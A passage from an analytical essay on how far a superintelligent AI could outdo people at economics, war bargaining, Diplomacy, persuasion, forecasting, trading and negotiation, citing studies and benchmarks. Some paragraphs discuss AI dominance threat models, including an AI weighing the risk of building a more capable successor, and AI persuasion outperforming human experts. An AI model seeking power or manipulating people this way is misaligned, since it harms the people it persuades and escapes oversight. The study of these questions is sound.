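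According to the same reply, speed doesn't explain AlphaFold's success. Accuracy in predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40%, and AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. People's methods had caused the stall, not a limit in the problem itself. Slow human progress is therefore poor evidence that better results are impossible, though this doesn't show that elections are predictable.

### What economists and political scientists add

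Friedrich Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) against central planning. He argued that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo, and that no planner could collect it all. Prices let people respond to changes without having all that knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know what caused the shortage.

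Reasoning can't supply this kind of local knowledge, so Hayek's argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could run an economy by thought alone. The argument is less of an obstacle to an AI trading for profit. A trader can profit by noticing a few things before others do, without knowing more than the whole market, and an AI can use prices like everyone else. Copies of an AI could also collect local knowledge in many places at once, though they would need sensors or people to do so.

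Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) is about how people change their behaviour when a policy changes. For example, a country might have 5% unemployment when inflation is what people expect, and half a percentage point less for each point of unexpected inflation. If people have long expected 2% inflation, an adviser who looks at past data will find that years with 4% inflation had 4% unemployment, and may conclude that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. It would at first, but once people expected 6% inflation, they would set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment would return to 5% with inflation still at 6%.

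In chess, by contrast, a bishop moves the same way whatever strategy the players adopt. More data from the old policy wouldn't have helped the adviser, however good it was at finding patterns. Lucas's remedy was to model how people form their expectations, and a more intelligent adviser might do that better. Such an adviser might also gain for a while by acting before anyone noticed the change, like Akerlof's seller with secret expertise.

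The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to war, because both lose something by fighting. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The first country can expect 50 from a war and the second 30. Any settlement that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is better for both.

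If a brilliant strategist raised the first country's chance of winning to 80%, the range would move to between 70 and 90. Better play could gain the country a lot without any fighting, but only if the other side believed in it. A bluffing country would make the same claim, and demonstrating a secret plan could ruin the plan. Fearon concluded that rational leaders may go to war because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically solve either problem.

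Economists have also written about dominance by AI itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans considered an AI that wants only to make paperclips and could gain power by developing a more capable AI. The new AI might then take the first AI's resources, so the first AI has the same reason to fear its creation as people have to fear theirs. Under some conditions, it will choose not to build the new AI. This reason for restraint disappears if the first AI can solve the control problem, which people haven't solved.

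Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have far more of. His *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) compares people who expect an intelligence explosion to imaginary people who expect a grand theory of "betterness" to improve everything at once. General-purpose models have since improved at many tasks together, which suggests that there is more to general ability than Hanson allowed. But they have improved very unevenly, so a model with a high average may still be weak at the skills that decide a particular contest.

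### Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is one of the few board games that resemble politics. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that predicted what the other players would do, chose its moves and wrote messages to match. Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. Cicero had a clear advantage, but its opponents were mostly good amateurs who hadn't had a chance to practise against it. The researchers had no way to measure how far it was from the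 best possible play.

Self-play alone wouldn't have prepared Cicero to play with people. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained entirely by self-play in a version of the game without messages. Its play was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from human games. Diplomacy seems to have several equilibria, and an agent that has learned one can do badly among players who follow another. Cicero's developers therefore kept its play close to human play. Their success supports applying methods from games to politics, but only with plenty of data about how the people involved behave.

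Negotiation may also have contributed less to Cicero's results than its scores suggest. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen more games, in which Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. The researchers concluded that it relied on good tactics.

### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical about manipulation by AI. They remarked that being much cleverer than a dog is little help in talking it out of a bone. A reader replied that a rock is even harder to persuade. An argument can only affect a listener who can follow it, so people may be easier to persuade than dogs.

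In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. AI's earlier successes in persuasion had mostly been against ordinary people. For example, *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 won most one-to-one debates when given personal information about its opponents.

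These results count against the view that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The two had already discussed a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often donate willingly. Someone persuaded to donate may be glad they did. *AI is not normal technology* also mentions people who harmed themselves or planned violence after long exchanges with chatbots. Those cases are closer to what the prediction covers, but nobody knows what those people would have done without the chatbots, or whether a human could have influenced them as much.

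The experiments also do not show near-optimal persuasion. A persuader could triple a canvasser's results and still fail to persuade most people, and no theory predicts how much the best possible message would raise.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is easier to score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

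According to Forecasting Research Institute figures cited in *AI is not normal technology*, language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting. They were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, but the institute's trend line has them catching up by mid-2027. In summer 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. *AI is not normal technology* concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing. That seems premature, because their prediction was about trained people and teams, and matching superforecasters wouldn't mean meaningfully outperforming them.

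The scores don't show how close a forecaster is to the best possible score. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know beforehand. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60% scores 0.22. Nearly all of the second person's score is irreducible error, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But nobody knows that the true figure is 70%, so nobody can tell how much of a score is avoidable error.

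Small differences in accuracy can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and the event's true probability is 70%. A perfect forecaster could stake a quarter of their money on it. After 100 independent bets like this, they would typically have nearly nine times as much as they started with, although their Brier score is less than 5% better than the market's. Real opportunities are scarcer, because buying a contract pushes up its price and other traders notice. Even so, people who forecast almost as well as possible could still lose heavily to someone slightly better.

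### Trading and bargaining

Tests of AI in trading have been small. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, and four of the six lost money. One short run per model is too little to separate skill from luck, and no human traders took part for comparison.

In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers and bargain with them, and some try to cheat it. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times the better result. The estimate is informal and newer models may have closed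 some of the gap, but these two were far from optimal in a business much simpler than a real one.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had people write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between the AIs. Warm negotiators tended to get better results overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming more of the gains. The competition compared AI negotiators only with one another, so it doesn't show how they would do against people or the best possible negotiator.

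Economists know the best possible result in one simple kind of bargaining. A seller and a buyer each value an item at somewhere between $0 and $100. All amounts are equally likely, and neither knows the other's valuation. Each names a price in secret, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. The buyer has a reason to offer less than the item is worth to them, and the seller has a reason to ask for more. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at $60 offers about $48, and a seller who values it at $40 asks for about $52. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at $50.

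Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no other bargaining rules would capture more of the possible gains in this situation, as long as both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidizes the deal. Even under these rules, two ideal bargainers miss about 44% of the sales that would have benefited both, and cleverer bargaining by both sides can't recover them. A machine could do better only by changing the situation, for instance by learning what the item is worth to the other side or by proving what it is worth to its own side.
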